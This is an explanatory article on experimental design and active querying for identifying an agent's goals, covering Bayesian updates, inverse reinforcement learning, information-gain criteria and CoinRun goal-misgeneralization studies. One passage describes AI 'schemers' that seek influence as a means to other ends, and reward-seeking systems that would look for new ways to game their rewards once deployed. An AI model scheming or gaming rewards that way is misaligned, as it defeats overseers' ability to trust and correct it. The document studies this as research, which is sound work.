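# Optimal experimental design and active querying for identifying an agent's goals

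## Why watching an agent does not settle what it wants

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing experiments that teach the investigator as much as possible. Machine-learning researchers call it active querying when an algorithm makes that choice itself, one question at a time, based on the answers so far. Both can be used to identify the goal of an agent, meaning a person, an animal or a computer program that chooses among actions.

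Ordinary behaviour usually fits several goals at once. A colleague who walks down to the café at ten every morning may want coffee, or she may want to see the friends who meet there at that time. As long as the café is the only place she can find either, both goals lead to the same behaviour, and watching her for a year separates them no better than watching her for a week. Asking her would probably settle the question, but an investigator can't ask a mouse, and asking works badly with anyone who has a reason to distort the answer.

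Changing her surroundings would help more. With a coffee machine on her own floor, she would mostly stay upstairs if she wanted coffee and keep walking down if she wanted company.

Each candidate explanation here is a *goal hypothesis*, a statement of what the agent is pursuing that is precise enough to predict its behaviour in a given situation. "She likes the café" is not a goal hypothesis, because it doesn't predict what she will do once the machine arrives. The candidates together form the *hypothesis set*. A *test* is a situation that the investigator builds or selects and puts the agent in, and the *outcome* is what the investigator records the agent doing there. The *prediction* of a goal hypothesis is the probability it assigns to each possible outcome, which statisticians call the likelihood.

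In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues ask researchers to write each theory of human behaviour as a model that can generate simulated data. They point out that most experimenters still choose their designs by intuition and convention. In some cases, researchers ran many experiments before anyone noticed that the rival models predicted the same results under the conditions being tested.

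What an observer can learn about an agent's goal from an action depends on the alternatives the agent passed up, and the investigator controls those alternatives. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed sixteen people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Goal A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, with a wall between the dot and both. While the dot went round the end of the wall, people rated A and B about equally likely, since the route was more or less the shortest one to either. Once the dot took a step up or down beyond the wall, people could tell which goal it was heading for. The researchers then cut a gap in the wall and had the dot take the same route round it. This time people rated B less likely well before the dot had cleared the wall, because a dot on its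 way to B would have gone through the gap.

### From a goal to a prediction

To turn "she wants coffee" into probabilities, researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in, and its *actions* are the moves open to the agent in each. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward* is a number for how much the agent gains or loses at each step. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Baker and colleagues use golf as an illustration: the state includes the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, the dynamics capture the uncertainty about where the ball will land, and every stroke costs one point. The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as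 possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state.

Whereas planning computes a policy from a reward, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified degeneracy as its central problem, meaning that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal. Observing the agent in well-chosen mazes can partly resolve this ambiguity.

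A reward predicts an agent's actions only when combined with an assumption about how well the agent pursues it. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the reward the agent can expect, now and later, if it takes a and chooses well from then on. The simplest assumption is that the agent is optimal and always takes the action with the largest Q, which gives that action a predicted probability of 1 and the rest 0.

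Real agents are less tidy, so most work uses the *softmax* rule, under which better actions are more probable without being certain:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in state s. As the *temperature* σ falls towards 0, the agent becomes optimal, and as σ grows, the agent comes closer to choosing at random. (Baker and colleagues use the inverse, β, so a higher number means less noise.) Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately and interpret it differently. Economists treat the agent as optimal and attribute the apparent randomness to influences that the agent can see and the observer cannot. In the machine-learning version, the agent directly prefers to vary its choices. The economists' interpretation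 suits the colleague well, since she may have a sore knee or a deadline on any given morning.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose the colleague gains 3 from getting what she wants and loses 1 from the walk, and the softmax temperature is 1. Each morning she either walks down or stays upstairs. Before the machine arrives, walking down is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and staying upstairs is worth 0 whether she wants coffee or company, so the softmax rule gives the walk a probability of 0.88. After it arrives, staying upstairs is worth 3 and walking down is still worth 2 if she wants coffee, while the values don't change if she wants company.

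| Situation | Outcome | Prediction if she wants coffee | Prediction if she wants company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine upstairs | She walks down | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Machine upstairs | She walks down | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the investigator's earlier probability for each hypothesis by the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the investigator starts at 0.5 for each goal, the machine goes in, and the colleague walks down anyway. Company gets 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and coffee gets 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. Rescaling gives the new probabilities, called the *posterior*, which are 0.77 for company and 0.23 for coffee. If she walks down again the next morning, and her goal is the only thing linking the two choices, company rises to 0.91. Without the machine, her walking down has probability 0.88 under both goals, so both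 stay at 0.5 however many times she does it.

The strength of the inference depends heavily on the temperature. At σ = 0.5, that first walk would have put the probability of company at 0.89; at σ = 2, it would have reached only 0.66. If the agent were assumed to be optimal, a single walk would rule coffee out completely, even though the machine may have been out of beans that morning. No later evidence could bring coffee back, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability, and a probability of 0 stays at 0. Baker and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of fit. A model with little noise fits agents that take the shortest path very well and erratic ones very poorly, while a noisy model fits nearly all agents moderately well and none closely.

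How much has the investigator learned? The usual measure of remaining uncertainty is *entropy*, which for hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, as much as the toss of a fair coin, and a certainty has 0. In the café the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.78 after the first walk past the new machine and to 0.42 after the second. A single result can also push it up. An investigator who began 90% sure of coffee would have started at 0.47 bits, and the first walk would have left them at 0.84, less certain than before and rightly so. Averaged over the possible outcomes, though, a test never increases entropy. That average reduction is the expected information gain, by which an investigator can pick, for instance, levels of the video game CoinRun that separate an agent seeking the coin from one that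 merely runs to the right.

This arithmetic assumes that the colleague knows about the machine. If she doesn't, her walk downstairs is no evidence against her wanting coffee. Behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs, so the investigator has to know or assume one to infer the other. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), the goal is known and the belief is inferred. An agent tries to cure a patient by choosing between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and finds the value of α at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose the first treatment works only when the variable is 1 and the second only when it is 0. If an optimal agent switches at α = 1/3, it must believe that the first treatment is twice as effective as the second, each in the case where it works. Economists studying goals often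 assume instead that people's beliefs match the true odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems, where observed behaviour can leave both an agent's reward and its model of the world undetermined, and therefore also what it will do when conditions change.

### Who asks the question

Psychologists ask what people and animals want, and they have also studied how early in life people begin to ask the same question. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* recounts a classic experiment by Woodward in which six- and nine-month-old babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Those reaches are equally consistent with wanting the toy and with going to that spot. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* uses the standard way of separating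 the two explanations, which is to move the chosen toy to a new place and have the agent either follow it or go for the other toy. In experiments of this type, infants tend to look longer when the agent switches toys, as if they had taken the toy to be the goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also describes a psychologist who can rebuild a maze at will to work out a mouse's motives, and a marketer who watches visitors to a website to learn what they would value.

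Economists estimate preferences to predict choices under conditions that have never occurred. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data reveal little about the effects of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how they would act under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off and still cut carbon emissions. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimated preferences, and nobody could test the new rates first.

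The problem is newer for researchers who train AI systems, and odder in one respect because they chose the reward themselves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, led by a partner that already knew the order. Throughout training, visiting the spheres correctly and following the partner produced the same behaviour. The researchers then swapped the partner for one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, and kept following while its score, which it could see, sank further below zero. In another trial they turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so the trial showed a limit of its abilities and gave no evidence about its goal. A useful test has to create a situation where the rival goals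 would lead to different behaviour and the agent is still able to pursue either one.

Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. They do not claim that the agent represents the goal internally or desires it, and predicting its behaviour does not require that claim.

People who study more capable AI systems worry about the same ambiguity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward or influence for its own sake, "schemers" that want influence as a means to some further end, and systems driven by a patchwork of narrower habits that happen to score well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why the distinction matters even though all three may behave alike in training. A system that games its tests out of narrow habit is unlikely to pursue new strategies, whereas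 a capable one that wants the reward itself has reason to look for new ways of getting it once it is in use. This argument concerns what selection could produce. It doesn't establish which kind a given system is, and neither would observing more training behaviour if all three kinds behave alike there.

The café was an easy case because there were only two hypotheses, somebody thought of the coffee machine, and observing for another morning took little effort. An investigator may instead have thousands of candidate rewards, or tests that each take hours of computing or a volunteer's time. They then have to work out which test to run next, how many tests it will take to tell the candidates apart, and when to stop. The true goal may also not be among the candidates, just as the colleague may want neither coffee nor company and simply like the stairs.

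## Choosing game levels that separate a coin-seeking agent from a right-moving one

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a single coin. A program generates the levels, and researchers can edit the program to put the coin wherever they like.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. After the agent had become good at this, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

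At least three goals fit the training runs: collecting the coin, moving right, and reaching the end wall. Moving the coin separates the first goal from the other two. To separate moving right from reaching the wall, researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

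The training method also produces a second network, the *critic*, which estimates future reward. Its estimates rose steeply near the end of the level and were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. In a typical level with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic's estimates therefore fit the goal of reaching the end wall, but the agent's movements fit the goal of moving right, so an investigator who inferred the goal from the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

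Langosco and colleagues also considered that an agent might have no goal. In a small grid world, they computed how probable each recorded path was under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, one for every square, and under a mixture of policies that pursue nothing. The calculation gave a probability above 0.99 of being goal-seeking to an agent that kept going to where its target used to be, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in anything much larger than a grid.

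### Why a randomly placed coin is a weak test

CoinRun levels run from left to right, so a character that crosses the whole level gets many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then ran it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. They also wrote a policy that ignored the screen and always moved right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent took the coin in 59.13% of levels, and the written policy took it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the agent's result could be read as that of a slightly clumsy agent that wants the coin.

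A gap of 3.63 percentage points over 50,000 levels is too large to be luck, but it is poor evidence that the agent was after the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent passed more coins because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and so survived longer. They also saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely in one level while the coin lay in view behind it, which supports this explanation.

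They also trained an agent that did go for the coin. Their method derived two candidate rewards from unrewarded play on the new levels, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, this agent turned back for the coin in the level where the first agent had got stuck, but it took the coin in only 71.70% of levels. On a random level, then, an agent that wants the coin picks it up about seven times in ten, compared with about six in ten for one that doesn't.

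(Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently, counting the levels in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end, so their figures do not line up with these.)

### Distinguishing levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) sort levels by whether they could reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. The true goal is the one the designer intended, and the proxy goal is one that usually goes with it. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than a chosen margin, C, below the best possible score on the true goal.

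One of their games has a mouse in a maze, with cheese as the true goal and the top left corner as the proxy. If the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing. If it is elsewhere, the level is distinguishing "in most cases". It follows from the definition that the exceptions are levels where the cheese lies on every shortest route to the corner, since a mouse heading for the corner eats it on the way. Similarly, an agent that only moves right in CoinRun collects many randomly placed coins on its way.

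The definition requires only one bad policy, so a level with two equally short routes to the corner and cheese on one of them counts as distinguishing, even though a corner-seeking mouse may well take the route with the cheese. That may be good enough for training, but an investigator choosing the next test needs to know how often each goal would lead to each outcome.

Distinguishing levels matter in training because only they penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy. In the corner game, agents given standard training on random levels kept going for the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a similar game, with the cheese usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to stop agents pursuing the proxy. Langosco and colleagues had found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem.

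Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that search for levels with high *regret*, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent following a proxy has high regret on levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior, so the search finds distinguishing levels without anyone having to guess the proxy. In the corner game, these methods worked when 1% of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing. But they need a good estimate of the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, the most flexible of these methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results. An investigator could use the same search to find test levels if the intended goal is known and easy to score.

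### Expected information gain

Lindley proposed a way to put a number on a test in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. His measure is the expected information gain, the average fall in entropy from the café example:

EIG(t) = H(goal) − Σ P(y | t) H(goal | y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y of test t, and P(y | t) is the probability of outcome y averaged over all the goals, weighted by their current probabilities. Computed this way, the investigator has to work out a new posterior for every outcome of every test under consideration. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used an equivalent form that avoids this:

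EIG(t) = H(outcome) − Σ pᵢ H(outcome | goal i)

Here pᵢ is the current probability of goal i. The first term is large when the investigator can't tell what will happen. The second is small when the outcome is nearly certain under each goal. A good test has both properties, so the outcome must be nearly certain under each goal but differ between goals.

This example gives the three CoinRun goals equal probabilities and uses three tests. The rates below are invented. Test A is an ordinary training level. In test B, the coin sits off the rightward route, for example on a ledge. In test C, a column that looks like the end wall stands halfway along the level, and the investigator records whether the agent stops at it.

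| Test | Outcome recorded | Coin | Rightward | End wall | Bits at the start | Bits after C, if the agent doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches the end | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Picks up the coin | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.256 | 0.290 |
| C | Stops at the column | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.365 | 0.163 |

For test C, the overall probability of a stop is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8)/3 = 1/3, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. The entropies under the three separate goals are 0.469, 0.469 and 0.722, which average 0.553, so the difference is 0.365 bits. For test B, the overall probability of a pick-up is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The average under the separate goals is 0.744, so the difference is 0.256. For test A, the difference is 0 because the outcome has the same probability under all three goals, however uncertain it is.

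So the investigator runs C. Suppose the agent doesn't stop. The coin, moving-right and end-wall hypotheses gave that outcome probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so Bayes' rule changes their equal starting probabilities to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Running C again can't separate the first two, because they give the same predictions for C. B is now expected to give 0.290 bits of information and C only 0.163, so the investigator runs B next. If the agent then misses the coin, the probability of the moving-right hypothesis rises to 0.73.

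If the agent had stopped at the column, the probability of the end-wall hypothesis would have risen to 0.8. A second run of C would then have been expected to yield 0.25 bits and a run of B only 0.10, so the investigator should have run C again. An adaptive design can choose the second test based on the first result. Over two tests it yields 0.643 bits on average, about 8% more than the 0.593 bits from the best pair fixed in advance, one run each of B and C.

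The gains from adaptive selection can be much larger when there are more hypotheses, because a fixed suite then wastes more of its tests. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, simulated tossing several coins to find the odd one, which came up heads 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. With three coins, an adaptive rule that always tossed the coin currently most likely to be the odd one needed 1,518 tosses on average, while choosing at random needed 2,695. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206, a fourfold difference.

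Valentin and colleagues also caution that human participants may notice the task adapting to them and change their behaviour, and that the experimenter must compute the next test quickly enough not to keep them waiting.

### Other ways to score a test

The rule that Meeter and colleagues simulated came from Box and Hill, who published it in 1967. Box and Hill wanted to maximise the expected fall in entropy, but found the integral awkward and maximised an upper bound instead:

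D(t) = Σ pᵢ pⱼ [I(i, j) + I(j, i)]

The sum runs over all pairs of hypotheses. I(i, j) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a test with a list of possible outcomes is

I(i, j) = Σ P(y | i) log₂ [P(y | i) / P(y | j)]

This is the average number of bits by which one run of the test shifts the odds towards i and away from j when i is true. If a coin-seeking agent takes the coin in 71.7% of levels with randomly placed coins and a right-moving one does so in 59.1%, each level shifts the odds by only 0.05 bits on average when the agent is seeking the coin. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 6.6 bits, or roughly 130 of these levels. With the invented rates for test B, 0.9 against 0.3, six levels would be enough.

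In the CoinRun example, the Box and Hill criterion leads to the same choices as expected information gain. D is 0.59 for B and 0.80 for C at the start, and 0.65 for B and 0.33 for C once the agent has run past the column. The two criteria lead to different choices when a test would almost certainly settle a hypothesis that the investigator has nearly dismissed. Suppose earlier tests have lowered the probability that the agent wants the end wall to 0.05 and left the other two goals at 0.475 each. Test E has a permeable end wall with the coin behind it, and the agent stops at the wall with probability 0.999 if it wants the wall and 0.001 otherwise. Expected information gain slightly favours B, at 0.294 bits against 0.279 for E. The Box and Hill criterion gives 0.66 for B and 0.94 for E, so the investigator would use the next test on a hypothesis that hardly matters any more. Meeter and colleagues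 warned of this tendency. They also found it strange to maximise an upper bound, because a high upper bound on the gain doesn't guarantee a high gain.

They also pointed out that with only two hypotheses, the product p₁p₂ is the same for every test, so earlier results never change which test is preferred.

They mainly compared Box and Hill's rule with one by Chernoff, who provisionally assumed the leading hypothesis was true and chose tests to rule out its rivals, taking into account which was hardest to rule out. In one three-coin version of the odd-coin problem, Chernoff's rule needed 201 tosses on average, Box and Hill's 140, and a modified form of Chernoff's 115. Chernoff had proved his rule efficient in the long run, but early on the leading hypothesis is often wrong, and tests designed around it can be poor.

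#### Letting the rival adjust

So far each goal has come with fixed predictions. Real hypotheses usually have a few adjustable numbers, such as the softmax temperature, and a wrong goal with the right amount of noise can look a lot like the true one. Atkinson and Fedorov introduced *T-optimality* in 1975 for choosing between models of this kind. Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022), in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, write the criterion as

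T(w) = min over θ of Σ wₖ [f₁(xₖ) − f₂(xₖ, θ)]²

where xₖ is a test, wₖ is the share of trials spent on it, f₁ is the prediction of the hypothesis taken as true, and f₂ is the prediction of the rival with its adjustable numbers θ. The rival gets to choose the θ that brings it closest to f₁. The investigator then chooses the tests and shares that leave the largest gap even so.

In the café example with the new machine upstairs, the company hypothesis predicted a walk with probability 0.88 and the coffee hypothesis with probability 0.27, both at the same temperature. If the coffee hypothesis may use any temperature, it can give a higher probability by assuming a noisier colleague, but never above 0.5. The gap shrinks from 0.61 to 0.38, so the test still distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the company hypothesis had predicted a walk with probability 0.5, a sufficiently noisy coffee drinker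 would have matched it almost exactly.

T-optimality requires the investigator to assume which hypothesis is true, and the best design depends on that assumption. Atkinson and Fedorov extended the criterion to several rivals by scoring each design on how well it separates the assumed truth from its closest rival. With the invented CoinRun rates, B is the best test if the coin is the true goal, because in C an agent moving right behaves the same as one seeking the coin. If the end wall is the true goal, C is best. If moving right is the true goal, each test fails to rule out one rival, so the best design assigns 58% of trials to B and 42% to C. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) describes a version for cases where there is no reason to treat any one model as true. It averages over all pairs of models, weighting each comparison by its importance.

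A T-optimal design is a fixed test suite, though an investigator can recompute it as results come in. Mogalle and colleagues note that there is always an optimal design with at most one more test than the rival model has adjustable parameters. The squared gap suits measurements with the same bell-shaped error everywhere better than yes-or-no outcomes. A later variant, KL-optimality, replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence to handle other kinds of outcome.

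#### Counting votes

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by committee* (1992), had a simpler idea. Train several learners on the same data, let each of them predict the answer to every possible query, and ask the one on which they disagree most. For goals, the *expected disagreement* of a test is how often two goal hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict different outcomes:

ED(t) = Σ pᵢ pⱼ [i and j predict different outcomes]

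This sum runs over all ordered pairs, the bracket is 1 or 0, and each goal's prediction is its most likely outcome. Computing the sum requires no integration, and when there are too many hypotheses to go through, a few sampled from the posterior are enough.

The drawback is that the votes don't reflect confidence. We could add a test D to the CoinRun example, in which the coin lies beside a monster whose timing mostly determines whether the agent gets it. Under the three goals, the predicted probabilities of a pick-up are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45.

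| Test | Expected information gain (bits) | Box and Hill | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: coin off the route | 0.256 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| C: column midway | 0.365 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| D: coin beside a monster | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Expected disagreement rates all three levels the same, because in each one a single goal predicts a different outcome from the other two. An investigator who broke the tie by choosing D would learn almost nothing. Expected disagreement can also underrate a level. On a random-coin level, the two goals give pick-up rates of 0.717 and 0.591, so both predict a pick-up and the expected disagreement is 0, although the level is slightly informative.

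Houlsby and colleagues saw the first problem in practice. They compared nine ways of choosing which examples to label for a classifier, and query by committee did badly on an artificial data set with a patch of pure noise on the boundary between the classes. On many of the real data sets it was only slightly worse than information gain. The choice of method therefore depends on how noisy the agent is. When the agent nearly always acts in line with its goal, the vote is an adequate substitute for information gain and takes less computation.

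### When two tests work only as a pair

Investigators normally use all of these rules to choose one test at a time. Planning several tests ahead usually takes too much computation, because the number of possible plans grows very quickly. In many problems this greedy approach is provably close to the best plan, but it can also perform very badly.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in one fixed position might not recognise it in another. An agent that runs past a moved coin may therefore not want it, or may not see it as a coin. A level that tests only recognition would clear this up. But that level reveals nothing about the goal by itself, so an investigator who scores each test only by how much it reveals about the goal would give it a zero.

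In an extreme version of the café example, the coffee is at one end of a corridor, the colleague's friends are at the other, and the investigator has no idea which end she thinks has the coffee. Watching her turn left doesn't reveal her goal, because she may want coffee and think it is on the left, or want company and think the coffee is on the right. If a visitor asks her the way to the coffee, her answer reveals where she thinks it is but not whether she wants it. Each test on its own gives 0 bits about her goal, but the two together identify it. A greedy investigator skips both and checks whether she takes a mug, because that test gives perhaps 0.05 bits.

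Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, built a family of problems on this pattern to show how many extra tests the mistake can require. Applied to goals, an example might have 1,024 of them, each in two versions. One test reveals the version. Ten more each reveal one binary digit of the goal's number, but in a code that depends on the version, so they give no information about the goal until the first test has been done. Each remaining test checks for one particular goal. The version test and the ten digit tests are enough to identify the goal, for a total of eleven. A greedy investigator uses only the last group, because no other test is informative about the goal at first, and needs more than 500 tests on average.

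Scoring tests by their information about everything unknown, her beliefs as well as her goal, would fix the problem in the café example, because each test would then give a full bit of information. But this score fails in other cases. Golovin and colleagues describe one with many detailed hypotheses, all but one of which belong to the same goal, and one test for each hypothesis. Testing the exception is enough to identify the goal. Since every test removes the same amount of uncertainty about the details, the greedy investigator has no reason to choose that one first, and on average runs half the tests.

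Their own rule lists every pair of detailed hypotheses that belong to different goals, weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities, and picks the test expected to break pairs with the greatest total weight. A pair is broken once the results rule out at least one of its members. In the corridor there are four such pairs, and either test breaks three of them, so both now look worth running. Two hypotheses with the same goal never form a pair, so differences unrelated to the goal don't affect the choice of test.

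## Identifying a reward with a few well-chosen mazes

The CoinRun examples involved three goals that somebody had thought of beforehand. A mouse may value every square of a maze differently, so for a maze of 100 squares the hypothesis set contains every way of assigning a number to each square. Amin and Singh worked out how many mazes a psychologist who can rebuild the maze at will needs to find the right numbers. If the psychologist can build any maze, about twenty are enough.

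Amin and Singh define an *environment* as the states, actions and dynamics without the reward. The investigator puts the agent in an environment and observes its whole policy. They assume that the agent is optimal, understands each new environment, and has the same reward in all of them. The reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in.

### Differences that no behaviour can reveal

Some rewards have different numbers but always lead to the same behavior. A mouse that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 from four squares behaves like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding the same amount to every square gives the mouse the same extra reward wherever it goes, and multiplying every number by 3 only changes the units. Amin and Singh proved that any other difference between two rewards changes behavior in at least one environment. They therefore rescale each reward so that the worst state is worth 0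 and the best 1, and treat rewards that match after rescaling as the same.

An agent that values all states equally is harder to identify, because every policy is optimal for it. It could happen to behave just like a mouse that wants cheese, so no series of environments can rule out indifference. A method that always recognised indifferent agents would misidentify some agents that do care. Amin and Singh instead let their method give any answer when the agent is indifferent.

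The remaining ambiguity comes from the choice of environment. In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest route to square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through y when a shortest route goes through it. Changing the walls shows that the agent also values y. In another maze, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8 and nothing else of value in the maze, that choice makes sense only if y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

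### Twenty-one environments for a hundred states

To find the best state, the investigator pairs up the states and lets the agent, in each state, either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The state the agent chooses is worth at least as much as the other. One environment can test all 50 pairs. The investigator then pairs the 50 winners into 25 pairs and repeats the process until one state is left, which takes 7 environments in total. Finding the worst state in the same way takes another 7.

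In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying where it is and taking a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. It can never leave either of those two states. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. Suppose a state's true value is 0.3. The investigator first offers a gamble worth 0.5, and the agent takes it, which shows that the state is worth less than 0.5. The agent then declines a gamble worth 0.25 and takes one worth 0.375. After seven offers, the investigator knows that the value is between 0.297 and 0.305. Each state can have its own α, so the same seven environments work for all 98 states.

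That makes 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 environments for 100 states and a precision of 1%. In general the number grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. (The two knockouts could even share their environments. After the first round the best state is among the winners and the worst among the losers, and contests within one group don't interfere with contests within the other. That would cut the total to 14.)

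The count is only 21 because each environment reveals a whole policy, which contains up to 100 answers. A mouse that takes the gamble once ends up somewhere it can't leave, so watching it reveals nothing about its choices in other states. The search needs 884 single answers: 99 contests for each of the two knockouts and 7 gambles for each of 98 states. An investigator who can watch only one choice at a time should expect to need closer to 884 observations than 21.

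The investigator has to choose the environments adaptively, because they can't set up the gambles until they know which states are best and worst. Even if they knew this in advance, a fixed test suite would need a gamble at every 1% step, or 99 environments instead of the 7 needed with adaptive choice.

Adding known bonuses or penalties shortens the search further. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the investigator add one of any size to any state. The investigator can then use the same environment for every task, changing only the bonuses. In each state, the agent either stays or moves to a reference state whose value the investigator sets at 0. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight tasks narrow each of them to a range less than 0.01 wide, however many states there are. The known bonuses also fix the units, so only the added constant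 remains unknown. This method assumes that the agent values the bonus exactly as the investigator intends, which is plausible for a program but much less so for a mouse.

### When somebody else chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues also studied the case where the learner cannot choose the tasks. The learner acts for a person in one task after another. It makes a mistake whenever its policy is more than ε worse than the best one, and the person then shows what they would have done.

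The assistant keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each unknown number, that contains every reward still possible. It acts as if the reward at the centre were the true one. Each mistake produces a cut through the centre that discards half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. With d unknown numbers, each step shrinks the volume at least by the factor e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is only about 0.5% for 100 states. The true reward and its close neighbours always survive, so the shrinking has to stop, and the assistant makes at most

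2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For 100 states, one of which serves as the reference, and ε = 0.01, that is about 164,000. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since the best lower bound they proved grows only with d log(1/ε), which comes to a few hundred here. Either number is a long way from the eight tasks that suffice when the learner chooses them.

An assistant can make few mistakes without having identified the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the assistant can copy the person forever after one demonstration, and the reward stays as ambiguous as it was on the first day. The assistant learns about the reward only when a new task exposes an error. Learning from single paths instead of whole policies multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², or 10,000 at a precision of 1%.

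### When the investigator can only move walls

A psychologist with a real maze can add and remove walls, but can't make a single step lead from the bottom corner to the top. Amin and Singh therefore also considered the case where the investigator must choose from a limited set of environments.

What each observed policy adds is a set of inequalities. Write the reward R as a list with one number per state, Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π for the table under the policy the agent follows. Ng and Russell had shown that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

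(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of this formula compares the agent's own choice in one state with taking action a there once and then returning to the policy. In a maze of 100 squares, where the mouse can move in four directions or stay put, one observed policy yields 400 such comparisons. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities from all the environments so far form the *consistent set*, and the investigator wants to make its volume small.

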